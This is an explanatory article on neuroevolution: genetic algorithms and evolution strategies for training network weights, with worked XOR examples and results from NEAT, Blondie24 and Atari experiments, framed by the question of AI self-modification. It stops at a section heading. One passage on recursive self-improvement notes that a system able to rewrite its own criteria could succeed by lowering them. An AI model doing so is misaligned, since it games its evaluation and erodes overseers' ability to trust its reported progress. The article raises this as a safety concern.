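# Evolving neural-network weights as a route to self-modification, and the limits of evolutionary self-improvement

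## Weights, genetic algorithms and what counts as self-modification

Neuroevolution uses evolutionary search to set the numerical weights of an artificial neural network. A program makes random changes to a network, tests the altered copies on a task, keeps those that score well and repeats the process from them. Researchers have trained networks this way since the 1980s, mostly as an alternative to the gradient-based methods that dominate machine learning. The procedure is also related to the older idea of a machine that rewrites itself into something better. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, predicted in 1966 that once programs had a genuine capacity for self-improvement "a rapid evolutionary process will begin". *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) quotes this prediction alongside similar ones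 by I. J. Good and John von Neumann. Minsky had in mind a machine that improves its model of itself. Ordinary evolutionary search has no such model, and much of the interest in the subject is in how far a system can improve without one.

Self-modification here means that a system changes the weights or code that determine its own behaviour. Whether evolving weights counts as self-modification depends on what changes and what makes the change.

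### A network as a list of numbers

A neural network is a chain of simple calculations arranged in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds a constant, and usually passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function. A standard small example is a network for XOR ("exclusive or"), which should output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. No linear formula can do this; the best one outputs 0.5 whatever the input. A middle layer of two "hidden" units solves the problem. The solution in *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, is this:

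```
h1 = max(0, 1·x1 + 1·x2 + 0)
h2 = max(0, 1·x1 + 1·x2 − 1)
y  = 1·h1 − 2·h2 + 0
```

If both inputs are 1, the hidden units equal 2 and 1, and the output is 2 − 2 = 0. If only one input is 1, they equal 1 and 0, and the output is 1. If both inputs are 0, the output is 0.

The network's nine adjustable numbers, in reading order, form the vector θ = (1, 1, 0, 1, 1, −1, 1, −2, 0). Textbooks call the three added constants biases and distinguish them from weights, but here all nine count as weights. The number of weights is written d, so this network has d = 9. The vector determines everything the network does. Changing the eighth entry from −2 to −1 makes the network compute OR instead of XOR, because it then outputs 1 when both inputs are 1. It isn't apparent from the list alone that the eighth number makes this difference. A large language model is far more elaborate, but its weights also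 form one long vector, with d in the billions.

### Gradients, pretraining and fine-tuning

Training is the search for a good θ, and it needs a measure of how bad a given θ is. For XOR, a convenient measure is the mean squared error, which is the squared difference between the network's output and the right answer, averaged over all four inputs. The vector above has an error of 0. The OR version is wrong by 1 on one of the four inputs, so its error is 0.25.

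Suppose training has reached the OR version. Backpropagation computes how the error would respond to a small change in each weight. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams worked it out for networks with hidden units in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (1986). A forward pass produces the outputs. A backward pass then carries the error from the output towards the inputs, layer by layer, using the chain rule of calculus to calculate each weight's effect on the error. For the OR network, the nine sensitivities, which together form the gradient, are (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 1, 0.5, 0.5). Raising a weight with a positive entry increases the error, so gradient descent takes a short step with all the signs reversed. (For a score that should go up, the gradient itself points in the direction of steepest improvement.) A step of one tenth of the gradient changes all nine weights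 at once and reduces the error from 0.25 to about 0.10.

Rumelhart and colleagues describe the process as descent on a surface in weight space whose height is the error. They note that the backward pass has the same computational complexity as the forward pass, so finding the sensitivities of all the weights together takes little more computation than one run of the network. Backpropagation cannot work with a unit that jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold, because it requires usable slopes and the unit's slope is zero everywhere else.

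Language models go through this training in stages. In pretraining, gradient descent adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is further training of a network that already has general abilities. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the difference with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has only been pretrained, gives the name and then continues with calendar entries and other unrelated web text. The fine-tuned Tülu 3 405B names George W. Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

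For many tasks nobody can write down the right output token by token, but a program or a person can score a finished answer. Reinforcement learning uses these scores as rewards and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common version, the model writes a group of answers to each question, and the algorithm rates each answer by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. Gradient steps then make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, used groups of 16 answers and simple rules that rewarded correct results in the required format. Their model's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

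Such gains, like those from any fine-tuning method, including evolutionary ones, build on what the network already learned through gradient descent in pretraining. Lambert puts the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1 at 147,000 processor hours, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining the underlying model.

### The evolutionary loop

Evolutionary search doesn't use calculus. In the OR network, a mutation (a random change to the weights) might move the eighth weight from −1 to −1.5, which would reduce the error from 0.25 to 0.0625. An equally large move the other way, to −0.5, would raise the error to 0.5625. Backpropagation finds the right direction with one forward pass and one backward pass, while the evolutionary program finds it by building both altered networks and running each on all four inputs.

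A genetic algorithm uses random variation to produce a population of N candidate networks. It runs each one on the task and records a single score, its fitness. It then uses these scores to select what carries over to the next round, or generation, and repeats the process. Fitness can be any measurable quantity, such as points in a game or the share of problems solved, and it need not be differentiable.

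A single error score hides how the errors are spread across inputs. The best linear formula for XOR, which outputs 0.5 for every input, has a mean squared error of 0.25. The OR network is exactly right on three inputs and exactly wrong on the fourth, but it has the same mean squared error, so selection by that score cannot favor either.

The two main families of method differ in what survives from one generation to the next. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of separate candidates, each with its own weight vector. The fittest become parents, and their offspring are mutated copies, sometimes after crossover, which builds a new vector from parts of two parents. Quite different solutions can therefore coexist for many generations. An evolution strategy, in the sense usual in deep learning, keeps only one network. In each generation it tests N random perturbations of that network, moves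 the network towards those that scored well, and throws the perturbed copies away. (The name dates from the 1960s and 1970s, when it covered a wider family of methods, some of which also selected among separate candidates.)

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) applied an evolution strategy to all the weights of language models with up to eight billion parameters. They needed a population of only 30, whereas earlier work on networks a thousand times smaller had used 10,000 or more. Their main test was the Countdown task, in which a model must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. For example, given 100, 50, 6 and 3 and a target of 950, it can answer 100 × (6 + 3) + 50.

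Evolution strategies and GRPO both try random variations and reinforce those that score well, but they vary different things. GRPO samples varied answers from one set of weights. Qiu and colleagues vary the weights and have each perturbed model answer without randomly sampling words, so every difference in score comes from the weights. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) compares reinforcement learning to the conditioning of single actions, and evolution to natural selection among whole ways of life. The distinction was useful there because the training goal concerned the relation between a model's answer and its separate report about that answer, and a fitness score can cover both outputs together.

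### Who proposes, who judges, who sets the standard

In all these methods the network changes. It is another matter whether the network changes itself. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of self-improving AI systems, write one round of improvement as

Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ; Φₖ)

where X is the target of the change, Φ is the feedback, and I is the "Improver", the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies modifications. The subscript on I matters most here. In ordinary evolution X takes a new value in every generation, while I remains the same program from the first generation to the last.

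The Improver combines jobs that can be separated. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, sort the literature by what a system improves and who validates the improvement, and point out that both questions take the objective as given. If the objective counts as a separate part, a self-modifying system has four parts: the target that changes, the proposer of changes, the judge that scores them, and whoever or whatever sets the judge's standard.

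The judge and the standard are easy to confuse. In the XOR example, the judge is a short program that averages squared errors, and the standard is the table of right answers. Changing one entry in that table, so that two 1s should give 1, makes the same judge select for OR.

| Part | Evolving the XOR network | Fine-tuning by Qiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Nine weights | All the weights of a language model |
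| Proposer | A random-number generator and a selection rule | Random noise of a set size and an update rule |
| Judge | A program that averages squared errors | A program that scores answers to Countdown problems |
| Standard | The table of right answers for XOR | The rules of Countdown, which the researchers chose |

Only the target lies inside the network. It seems better to draw the system's boundary around the network and ask how many of the other three jobs its own weights take on. If the boundary also included the evolutionary program, the system would modify itself, but so would the system in every training run, even with plain gradient descent, and the term would no longer distinguish anything. Some classical evolution strategies moved a little of the process into the candidates. Each candidate carried the size of its own mutations along with its solution, so that selection acted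 on both. Later designs go further and let a network generate changes to its own weights.

### Three levels of self-improvement

Yampolskiy classifies self-improving software by what its changes achieve. The lowest level is modification, in which a program alters its own code without becoming better at anything, as some computer viruses do to escape detection. The next is improvement, which includes genetic algorithms because they tune a program's parameters against a well-understood fitness function and are unlikely to make the overall algorithm fundamentally more capable. He expects diminishing returns at this level, with large gains early and rarer, smaller ones later. The highest level is recursive improvement, in which each version of a system is better than the last at producing its successor. In 2015 he knew of no working example. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) adopt the same scheme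 in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. They place a system at the highest level only if its improvement mechanism has itself improved, and they judge that no deployed system has convincingly met this condition.

On this scale, mutation alone counts as modification, and selection turns it into improvement. The ordinary loop doesn't supply the last step, because it produces the thousandth generation the same way it produced the first, with the same random-number generator and the same selection rule. Yampolskiy uses Eliezer Yudkowsky's term "non-recursive optimization" for this arrangement, in which one component optimises a different one.

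Having the network generate its own mutations would not by itself change the level, since its mutations could be no better than those from a random-number generator. Even a good proposer can run out of improvements. In Yampolskiy's example, a program that makes other programs faster is run on its own code. It might gain 20% in speed the first time, 3% the second, and nothing after a few more rounds. The test in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) is whether a retained change alters how the next improvement comes about. An evolved network can fail that test no matter how high its fitness is.

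Chen and colleagues separate bounded self-refinement, which works against a fixed external evaluator, from open-ended self-improvement, in which the criteria or the machinery of improvement also change. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers they surveyed belong to the bounded kind. The open-ended kind calls for caution because a system that may rewrite its own criteria can succeed by lowering them. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) therefore includes the requirement that standards stay testable independently of the rule being revised, and that people can distinguish goal changes they have authorised from drift they have not. Yampolskiy had already suggested that a program's goals and verification module might have to pass unchanged from one generation to the next, like the stretches of DNA that many related species share.

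To assess evolution as a route to self-modification, we need to ask which of the outside jobs (proposing changes, judging them and setting the standard) it can move into the network, and with what drawbacks. It is slow, because random search learns only by testing candidates in full. Selection also favours whatever the fitness test rewards, which may not be what the test was meant to measure. And a network with several billion weights may score well without anyone knowing why, or what else it will do.

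## Genetic algorithms on weight vectors: selection, mutation and crossover

In the late 1980s, the American research company BBN was building software to pick out interesting signals in recordings of underwater sound. Montana and Davis, in *Training Feedforward Neural Networks Using Genetic Algorithms* (1989), used part of that problem to test whether a genetic algorithm could replace backpropagation. They had about 1,200 small pieces of sonar images, each centred on a line that an expert had labelled by type. The network had to classify a line as interesting or not from four measurements. It had hidden layers of seven and ten units and a single output, giving d = 126 weights. They trained it on 236 of the pieces.

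### One round of the algorithm

The algorithm needs an encoding, a way of writing a network as something it can copy and alter. Montana and Davis listed their network's 126 weights as real numbers in a fixed order. Many early genetic algorithms wrote each weight in binary instead, but Branke (1995) warns in the survey *Evolutionary Algorithms for Neural Network Design and Training* that larger networks then need strings of thousands of bits, which can slow evolution.

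Montana and Davis started with a population of N = 50 random networks. They drew the weights from a distribution that favoured values near zero but could produce large ones, because good networks tend to have mostly small weights but sometimes need a large one.

For selection, the program ran each network on the training examples and added up its squared errors. It ranked the networks by this total and drew parents at random, with the probability of selection falling by the same factor at each step down the ranking. That factor went from 0.92 to 0.89 over a run, which raised the best network's chance of being drawn from about 8% to 11%, compared with 2% if all 50 networks were equally likely. Poor networks kept a small chance of reproducing, which preserves some variety.

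The crudest mutation replaced each weight, with probability 0.1, with a random value. Adding the random value to the old weight worked better, presumably because the parents' weights were already better than random ones. The best version picked two units and changed all the weights leading into them. Montana and Davis reason that the weights leading into a unit work as a group, so changing a few whole groups is more likely to help than changing weights spread across the network.

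In the simplest form of crossover, the program took each weight from a randomly chosen parent. In the second, it copied all the weights leading into a unit from the same parent. In the most elaborate, it fed some inputs to both parents, compared the responses of their hidden units, and rearranged one parent so that units with similar responses were in the same positions. Averaged over ten runs, the three forms did about equally well.

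Replacement is the step that removes existing networks to make room for the children. Some genetic algorithms replace the whole population at once, while others replace only part of it. If the best network so far always stays in the population, the best score cannot get worse.

Montana and Davis's program also adjusted how often it used each operator, using it more when its children did well and less when they did badly. Part of the proposer therefore changed during the run, but a fixed rule outside the networks controlled the change.

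### Early comparisons with backpropagation

In the final experiment, Montana and Davis ran their genetic algorithm for 10,000 iterations and backpropagation for 5,000, because they estimated that one backpropagation cycle took at least as much computation as two iterations of the genetic algorithm. The genetic algorithm reached a clearly lower error. They attribute this to gradient descent getting stuck in local minima, valleys in the error surface that are not the deepest, while mutation and crossover can jump to a lower valley. In another experiment, they switched from evolution to gradient steps after 500 iterations, and the error dropped quickly and then hardly changed.

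This is weak evidence for a general advantage. It comes from one data set and one setting of backpropagation, and it covers only the error on the 236 training examples. A network can fit its training examples better and still do worse on new ones. Nearly a thousand other labelled pieces existed, but the comparison did not use them.

Other early results conflicted. Yao, in *Evolving Artificial Neural Networks* (1999), cites several groups whose genetic algorithms trained networks faster than backpropagation. He also cites Hiroaki Kitano, who found that a genetic algorithm followed by backpropagation was at best as efficient as the faster variants of backpropagation on very small networks, and far less efficient on larger ones. Yao suspects that much of the disagreement arose because some researchers compared a fast evolutionary method with plain backpropagation, while others compared a basic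 evolutionary method with fast backpropagation. Branke concluded in 1995 that evolution did not seem competitive with improved gradient methods at setting weights, and that it was promising mainly for problems where no gradient was available.

Cantú-Paz and Kamath ran a much more careful test in *An Empirical Comparison of Combinations of Evolutionary Algorithms and Neural Networks for Classification Problems*. They used 15 data sets, held out half of each from training, and repeated the split five times with the halves swapped. Their binary genetic algorithm encoded each weight in 16 bits. They also tried a more sophisticated evolutionary algorithm that used real numbers.

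| Training method | Mean accuracy on unseen data | Data sets significantly better / worse than backpropagation | Mean processor time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 83.35% | – | 10.1 seconds |
| Binary genetic algorithm | 85.38% | 3 / 0 | 277 seconds |
| Real-number evolutionary algorithm | 77.50% | 2 / 5 | 11.8 seconds |

Evolution gave no significant gain in accuracy on most of the data sets. The binary version was more accurate on three, but required about 27 times the average computation. Cantú-Paz and Kamath also used backpropagation to refine some or all of the evolved networks during the search. Mean accuracy fell slightly, and mean time rose to between one hour and 39 hours.

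### Why crossover damages networks

Crossover is supposed to combine the good parts of two parents. This often fails with neural networks because many different weight vectors can represent the same network. Researchers call this the competing-conventions problem, or the permutation problem.

The XOR network from the previous section shows how this happens. It has nine weights, three for each hidden unit and three for the output. Parent 2 below is the same network with its hidden units in the opposite order. Both parents answer every input correctly. The bar marks where crossover cuts the two weight lists and swaps their front parts.

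```
Parent 1:   1, 1,  0 | 1, 1, −1,    1, −2, 0
Parent 2:   1, 1, −1 | 1, 1,  0,   −2,  1, 0

Child 1:    1, 1,  0 | 1, 1,  0,   −2,  1, 0
Child 2:    1, 1, −1 | 1, 1, −1,    1, −2, 0
```

Child 1 has two copies of the unit that adds the inputs and has lost the unit that responds only when both are 1. Its output is −(x1 + x2), which is 0, −1, −1 and −2 on the four inputs. Its mean squared error is 3, compared with 0.25 for a network that always outputs 0.5. Child 2 has two copies of the unit that Child 1 lost and no unit that adds the inputs, and its error is 0.75. Mutating the output weights cannot fix Child 1. Both its hidden units compute the same sum, so the network can compute only a linear formula whatever the output weights are, and no linear formula solves XOR.

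The n hidden units in a layer can be arranged in n! orders without changing the network's output. If the units use tanh, reversing the sign of every weight into and out of a unit also leaves the output unchanged, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). This can be done to each unit independently, which gives another factor of 2ⁿ. With n = 10, the total is 3,628,800 × 1,024, or about 3.7 billion weight vectors that compute the same function. If a child gets a unit's incoming weights from one version and its outgoing weights from the sign-reversed version, that unit's contribution to the output has the wrong sign.

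This may matter less in practice than the arithmetic suggests. Branke and Yao both cite Peter Hancock, who found the problem less severe than others had supposed. Montana and Davis's results fit that view, since their elaborate matching of units gained them almost nothing. They had expected it to help mainly at the start of a run, before the networks in the population became similar. Once most networks descend from the same few ancestors, they share an ordering of units, so crossover does little damage but also has fewer differences to recombine.

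Reordering units cannot fix every case. Branke points out that one network may solve a task with units in roles A and B, while another uses roles C and D. A child with A and D may be useless however carefully the program aligns its parents' units. Many researchers chose the simplest remedy, which is to drop crossover and rely on mutation.

### Historical markings and species

In *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* (2002), Stanley and Miikkulainen kept crossover and added a record of ancestry to guide it. Their method, NEAT, evolves a network's structure along with its weights, starting from networks with no hidden units. A mutation can add a connection or split an existing one by putting a new unit in the middle. The connection into the new unit gets a weight of 1 and the connection out of it gets the old weight, so the network's behaviour changes only slightly at first.

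Every new connection gets the next number in a running count, and networks that inherit the connection also inherit its number. If the same structural change happens twice in one generation, both new connections get the same number. When two networks are crossed, the program lines up the connections with equal numbers and takes each one from either parent at random. If only one parent has a connection, the offspring inherits it only if that parent is the fitter one. The program can therefore align two networks of different sizes without analysing what any unit does.

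New structure usually lowers a network's fitness until its weights have had time to adjust, and ordinary selection would remove it before then. NEAT protects it by dividing the population into species. The distance between two networks is

δ = c₁E/G + c₂D/G + c₃W

E counts the connections that only one of the two networks has and whose numbers lie beyond the other network's range. D counts the remaining unshared connections. W is the average weight difference on the connections they share, and G is the number of connections in the larger network, or 1 if both are small. The coefficients c₁, c₂ and c₃ set how much each term matters. Two networks belong to the same species if the distance between them is below a threshold.

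The program gives each species offspring in proportion to its average fitness, which it computes by dividing each network's fitness by the size of its species and adding up the results. A large species therefore gets no advantage from its numbers, and a small new one has time to develop.

Stanley and Miikkulainen tested NEAT on balancing two poles of different lengths on a moving cart. It needed 3,600 trial networks on average, compared with 80,000 for an earlier method that used mutation and crossover on a fixed structure. ESP, a newer fixed-structure method, needed 3,800, not significantly more than NEAT. In a harder version without speed information, NEAT needed 33,184 and ESP 169,466.

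They then removed parts of the method one at a time on the easier task. Without crossover, the average number of trials needed rose from 3,600 to 5,557, so properly aligned crossover helps. Other parts mattered more. With a fixed structure of ten hidden units, 80% of runs failed. Without species, a quarter of runs failed and the successful ones needed an average of 25,600 trials. This comparison exaggerates the value of species, because the version without them also had to start from random structures, and a random start alone raised the average to 23,033.

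NEAT's historical markings record a unit's descent, which is only a rough guide to its function. Two units that arise separately but do the same job have different numbers, so a child can still inherit both. NEAT's networks were also tiny, with at most four hidden units on the easier pole-balancing task. Later researchers extended the approach to large networks mainly by evolving a compact set of rules that generates the weights, as in HyperNEAT, instead of evolving each weight directly.

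### Scaling each mutation to its effect

Even without crossover, mutation is difficult in large networks. Changing only a few weights at a time means that adjusting the whole network takes many generations, but changing thousands at once will probably disrupt what the network already does. Weights also differ greatly in their influence, and the effect of a change near the input of a deep network can grow as it passes through later layers.

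Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Mutations for Deep and Recurrent Neural Networks through Output Gradients*, made mutations smaller for influential weights and larger for the others. Their program saves a sample of the inputs that the parent network met during its test. It then uses backpropagation to find how strongly each output responds to each weight. For a weight w, the sensitivity is

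s = √( Σₖ ( average over inputs of |∂yₖ/∂w| )² )

where yₖ is the k-th output. The program draws an ordinary random mutation and divides the change to each weight by that weight's s.

In the XOR network, the seventh weight multiplies the first hidden unit, whose values on the four inputs are 0, 1, 1 and 2. The average is 1, so s = 1. The eighth multiplies the second hidden unit, whose values are 0, 0, 0 and 1, so s = 0.25. Safe mutation would therefore change the eighth weight four times as much, on average, as the seventh.

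This uses gradients that measure how much each weight affects the network's behaviour, rather than the gradient of the error. They don't show which direction of change is better, so selection is still needed to find it. Only the network has to be differentiable, not the task or its score.

On a memory task with a network of about 1,300 weights, ordinary mutation succeeded in 17 of 20 runs and two gradient-based variants succeeded in all 20. On a maze task with 16 hidden layers, only the variant that uses the formula above succeeded every time. A variant that needs less computation, because it sums the gradients before taking their magnitude, did no better than ordinary mutation. Positive and negative effects can cancel in that sum and make an important weight look safe to change. But when Lehman and colleagues moved to networks of 32, 64 and 101 layers, with up to about a million weights,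 the summed-gradient variant solved the maze significantly more often than ordinary mutation or the other variant they tried. They could not say what makes one variant suit a given task. The maze didn't need a network anywhere near that large, so the experiment is evidence that evolution can handle such networks, but not that it benefits from their size.

### Blondie24

The best-known success of evolved networks in the 1990s was in checkers. David Fogel and Kumar Chellapilla built Blondie24, a program that looked ahead using minimax, a standard search method that assumes each side will choose its best move. A neural network scored the positions at the end of the search, and an evolutionary algorithm set its weights.

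The candidates played one another. A win added one point, a draw added nothing, and a loss subtracted two. Selection used only the total over several games, with no information about which games or moves had gone well. Altered copies of the winners replaced the weakest players. In 1999 the resulting program played about 165 people on a gaming website and reached a rating of 2048, better than 99.61% of the site's players. It later beat a weakened version of Chinook, a leading checkers program.

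Fogel and Chellapilla did not teach the network any strategy, although the look-ahead search was ordinary hand-written code and contributed a good part of the program's playing strength. They supplied the rules and the points system for the fitness test, but the opponents came from the population, so the test grew harder as the players improved. AlphaZero, the board-game program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, also combined self-play, look-ahead search and a learned evaluation of positions, but it trained its network by gradient descent.

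### Four million weights without crossover

*Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan et al., 2017) tested a simple genetic algorithm on Atari video games, using a network of just over four million weights that received the screen image and chose the joystick moves. The usual assumption at the time was that such an algorithm could not train a network with millions of weights.

Their algorithm was deliberately simple and used no crossover. Each generation had 1,000 networks, and the 20 with the highest game scores became parents. The program made each child by picking one parent at random and adding a small random number (scale σ = 0.002) to each weight. The best network so far passed to the next generation unchanged. Because a single game score depends partly on luck, the top ten networks each played 30 more games to determine which was best.

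Storing and sending a thousand such networks would be slow, so Such and colleagues stored only their ancestry. A computer's random numbers come from a formula that always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, or seed. A child is

θₙ = θₙ₋₁ + σ·ε(τₙ)

where τₙ is a seed and ε(τₙ) is the list of four million random numbers it produces. One seed for the original network and one for each later mutation are enough to rebuild the child exactly. At 28 bits per seed, a network with 300 mutations behind it takes about 1,050 bytes. Its weights, stored in the usual way, would take about 16 million. The method cannot compress a network from any other source. It also gives a complete record of how a network came about, though the record is no help in understanding what the network does.

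Such and colleagues compared the result with an evolution strategy and with two gradient-based reinforcement learning methods, DQN and A3C, on 13 games. They also tried random search, which generates networks with random weights, tests them and keeps the best. These are the scores on six of the games:

| Game | DQN | A3C | Evolution strategy | Random search | Genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
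| Frostbite | 797 | 191 | 370 | 1,164 | 4,536 |
| Skiing | −13,062 | −10,911 | −15,443 | −7,679 | −6,502 |
| Venture | 163 | 23 | 760 | 488 | 969 |
| Kangaroo | 7,259 | 94 | 11,200 | 1,099 | 3,790 |
| Asterix | 4,359 | 22,140 | 1,440 | 1,197 | 1,850 |
| Enduro | 729 | −82 | 95 | 36 | 60 |

Over the 13 games, A3C scored best on four, and the other three trained methods scored best on three each. The genetic algorithm took about four hours on one powerful desktop computer, while DQN took seven to ten days. But DQN learned from 200 million frames of play and the others from a billion, so DQN used each frame much more efficiently. Such and colleagues call the comparisons preliminary because they had too few runs to test most of the differences.

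Random search did surprisingly well, beating DQN on three games, the evolution strategy on three and A3C on six. In Frostbite, one of its untrained networks crossed moving ice floes, built an igloo piece by piece and went inside. That network still had a median score of 3,170 over 200 games with varied starts.

The genetic algorithm beat random search on every game, significantly so on nine, so selection helped. But the three games on which it scored higher than every other method, Frostbite, Skiing and Venture, were also the three on which random search beat DQN. Its clearest wins came where good networks were already fairly common among random ones. That weakens the case for evolution as a general rival to gradient-based training, and suggests that some of these games were easier than they had seemed from the leading methods' scores.

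A harder test was to make a simulated humanoid robot walk, using a network of about 167,000 weights. The genetic algorithm succeeded, but it needed about 1,500 generations to reach the standard score, compared with about 100 for the evolution strategy. It also performed slightly worse, and Such and colleagues could not explain why the evolution strategy did better.

They expected crossover, diversity measures and other refinements to improve on their plain version. The same laboratory developed one such refinement, safe mutation. *Direct evaluation of progression or regression of disease burden in brain metastatic disease with Deep Neuroevolution* (2022) applied the approach outside games, to judge whether cancer that had spread to the brain was advancing or retreating. For language models, Qiu, Gan and colleagues used an evolution strategy instead of a genetic algorithm, on networks up to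 two thousand times larger than the Atari players.

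## Evolution strategies: one network moved by many random perturbations

An evolution strategy uses every score to move its one central network towards the perturbations that did well and away from those that did badly, whereas a genetic algorithm uses most scores only to reject networks. That may be partly why the simulated humanoid learned to walk in far fewer generations with the evolution strategy than with the genetic algorithm.

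### Where the update comes from

Write F(θ) for the fitness of the network with weights θ. An evolution strategy does not climb F itself. It climbs the average fitness of the networks scattered around θ:

J(θ) = E[ F(θ + σε) ]

ε is a list of d random numbers drawn independently from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The perturbation scale σ sets how widely the networks scatter, and E is the average over all possible draws of ε.

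Averaging smooths the fitness. Suppose a score jumps from 0 to 1 when a certain weight passes 3. F is flat on both sides of the jump, so its gradient there is zero and can't be used to find the jump. With σ = 0.5, about 2% of the perturbed networks pass 3 when the central weight is 2, and about 16% do when it is 2.5. The average score, J, therefore rises towards the jump even where F is flat.

To find that slope, write the average as an integral over every network x that a perturbation could produce, with each weighted by its probability density p(x):

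J(θ) = ∫ F(x) p(x) dx, where p(x) is proportional to exp(−|x − θ|² / 2σ²)

Moving θ does not change the fitness of any particular network x. It changes only how likely the program is to test x. The derivative therefore falls on p alone, and it equals p(x)(x − θ)/σ². Since x − θ = σε, the gradient of the average is

∇J(θ) = E[ F(θ + σε) ε ] / σ

No derivative of F appears in this formula, so F can be any score at all. A program cannot average over every possible draw, so it draws N perturbations and uses the estimate

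g = (1/Nσ) Σ F(θ + σεᵢ) εᵢ

It then replaces θ with θ + αg, where the learning rate α scales the step. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) brought this version of the method to deep learning in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*. Other fields had already derived the same estimator under names such as simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation and zero-order gradient estimation.

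### One step by hand

The network that computes OR instead of XOR gives a small example. Only the seventh and eighth of its nine weights can change, so d = 2. They start at (1, −1), where the mean squared error is 0.25. The fitness is minus the error, so higher is better. Backpropagation gave sensitivities of 1 and 0.5 for these weights, so the exact gradient of the fitness is (−1, −0.5).

Take σ = 0.1 and four perturbations, in two pairs with opposite signs:

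| ε | Weights tested | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | (1.1, −1.1) | −0.3075 |
| (−1, 1) | (0.9, −0.9) | −0.2075 |
| (0.5, 1.5) | (1.05, −0.85) | −0.3919 |
| (−0.5, −1.5) | (0.95, −1.15) | −0.1419 |

The program multiplies each ε by its fitness, adds up the results and divides by Nσ = 0.4:

```
First pair:     −0.3075·(1, −1)    − 0.2075·(−1, 1)       = (−0.100,   0.100)
Second pair:    −0.3919·(0.5, 1.5) − 0.1419·(−0.5, −1.5)  = (−0.125,  −0.375)
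Sum:                                                        (−0.225,  −0.275)
Divided by 0.4:                                             (−0.5625, −0.6875)
```

The estimate is about 24 degrees away from the exact gradient. With α = 0.2, the weights move to (0.8875, −1.1375) and the error falls from 0.25 to 0.108, lower than for any of the four networks tested. A step along the exact gradient with the same α would have reduced the error to 0.083. Four tests are enough for a fair estimate in two dimensions, but with billions of weights, a few dozen random directions cover almost none of the space.

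### Pairs, normalised scores and shared seeds

The opposite signs in the table matter because without them the formula can move the weights the wrong way. If the program had drawn only the second and fourth perturbations, which both improved on the original network, the formula would give about (1.39, 0.03), raising the first weight when it should fall. This happens because all the fitness values are negative, so the formula moves the central network away from every perturbation, even the good ones. With positive values, it would move the network toward every perturbation, even the bad ones.

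These pushes cancel out over many draws because the perturbations average zero. *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) shows that subtracting the central network's own fitness from every score changes the estimate by a random amount that averages zero and whose typical size shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Testing each perturbation with both signs removes the pushes at any N, because anything that raises or lowers both scores equally drops out of their difference. That difference, divided by 2σ, measures the slope of the fitness along ε. The drawback is that each direction requires two tests.

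Another remedy is to normalise the scores within each generation. Qiu and colleagues subtracted the generation's mean from each score and divided by the standard deviation, so the update moves towards networks that scored above average and away from those that scored below it. Salimans and colleagues used paired perturbations and also replaced the scores with their ranks, which stops one extreme score from dominating the update. Both kinds of normalisation also make the step size independent of the units, so a game scored in thousands doesn't produce larger steps than one scored in single digits.

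Random seeds, which allowed the Atari genetic algorithm to store a network as a short list of numbers, help evolution strategies even more. If every computer knows every other computer's seed, each can regenerate all the perturbations, so they only need to send one another a single score per test. Each then computes the same update and arrives at the same new network. By contrast, gradient-based methods spread over many machines must exchange whole gradients, with one number for every weight.

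### Robots and Atari games in 2017

Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI used these shared seeds to run one search across many processor cores. In their hardest robot task, a simulated humanoid learned to walk in about 11 hours on a single 18-core machine, roughly as long as with reinforcement learning. On 80 machines with 1,440 cores in total, it took 10 minutes.

The method was faster but often needed more data. On six simulated robot tasks, it was compared with TRPO, a gradient-based reinforcement learning method. To match TRPO's final performance, evolution needed about seven and eight times as much simulated experience on the two harder tasks, a hopping robot and a walking one, and between 0.3 and 1.2 times as much on the other four. On 51 Atari games, evolution used a billion frames per game, compared with 320 million for the published results of A3C. It scored higher on 23 games and lower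 on 28. The total computation was about the same despite the extra frames, because evolution skips the backward pass and doesn't train a second network to predict future rewards. Training on each game took about an hour with 720 cores.

Some networks had to be adjusted before the method worked. In some Atari games, a randomly perturbed network tended to choose the same action whatever was on the screen. If all the perturbed networks play equally badly, their scores contain no information about which way to move the weights. Salimans and colleagues largely fixed the problem by adding a form of normalisation inside the network, which made it respond to small changes in the image.

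They also explain why evolution suits long tasks. In reinforcement learning, each random action adds noise to the estimate of which actions helped, so the variance of a simple estimate grows almost in proportion to the number of steps. Evolution draws its randomness once, before the task begins, so that source of noise does not grow with the length of the task. Reinforcement learning can reduce the noise, for example by giving less weight to distant rewards, but such methods can bias the estimate when actions have lasting effects. The argument applies more strongly to language models than to most games, since a model may write thousands of tokens before it receives a single score.

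### Why an average favours weights that tolerate disturbance

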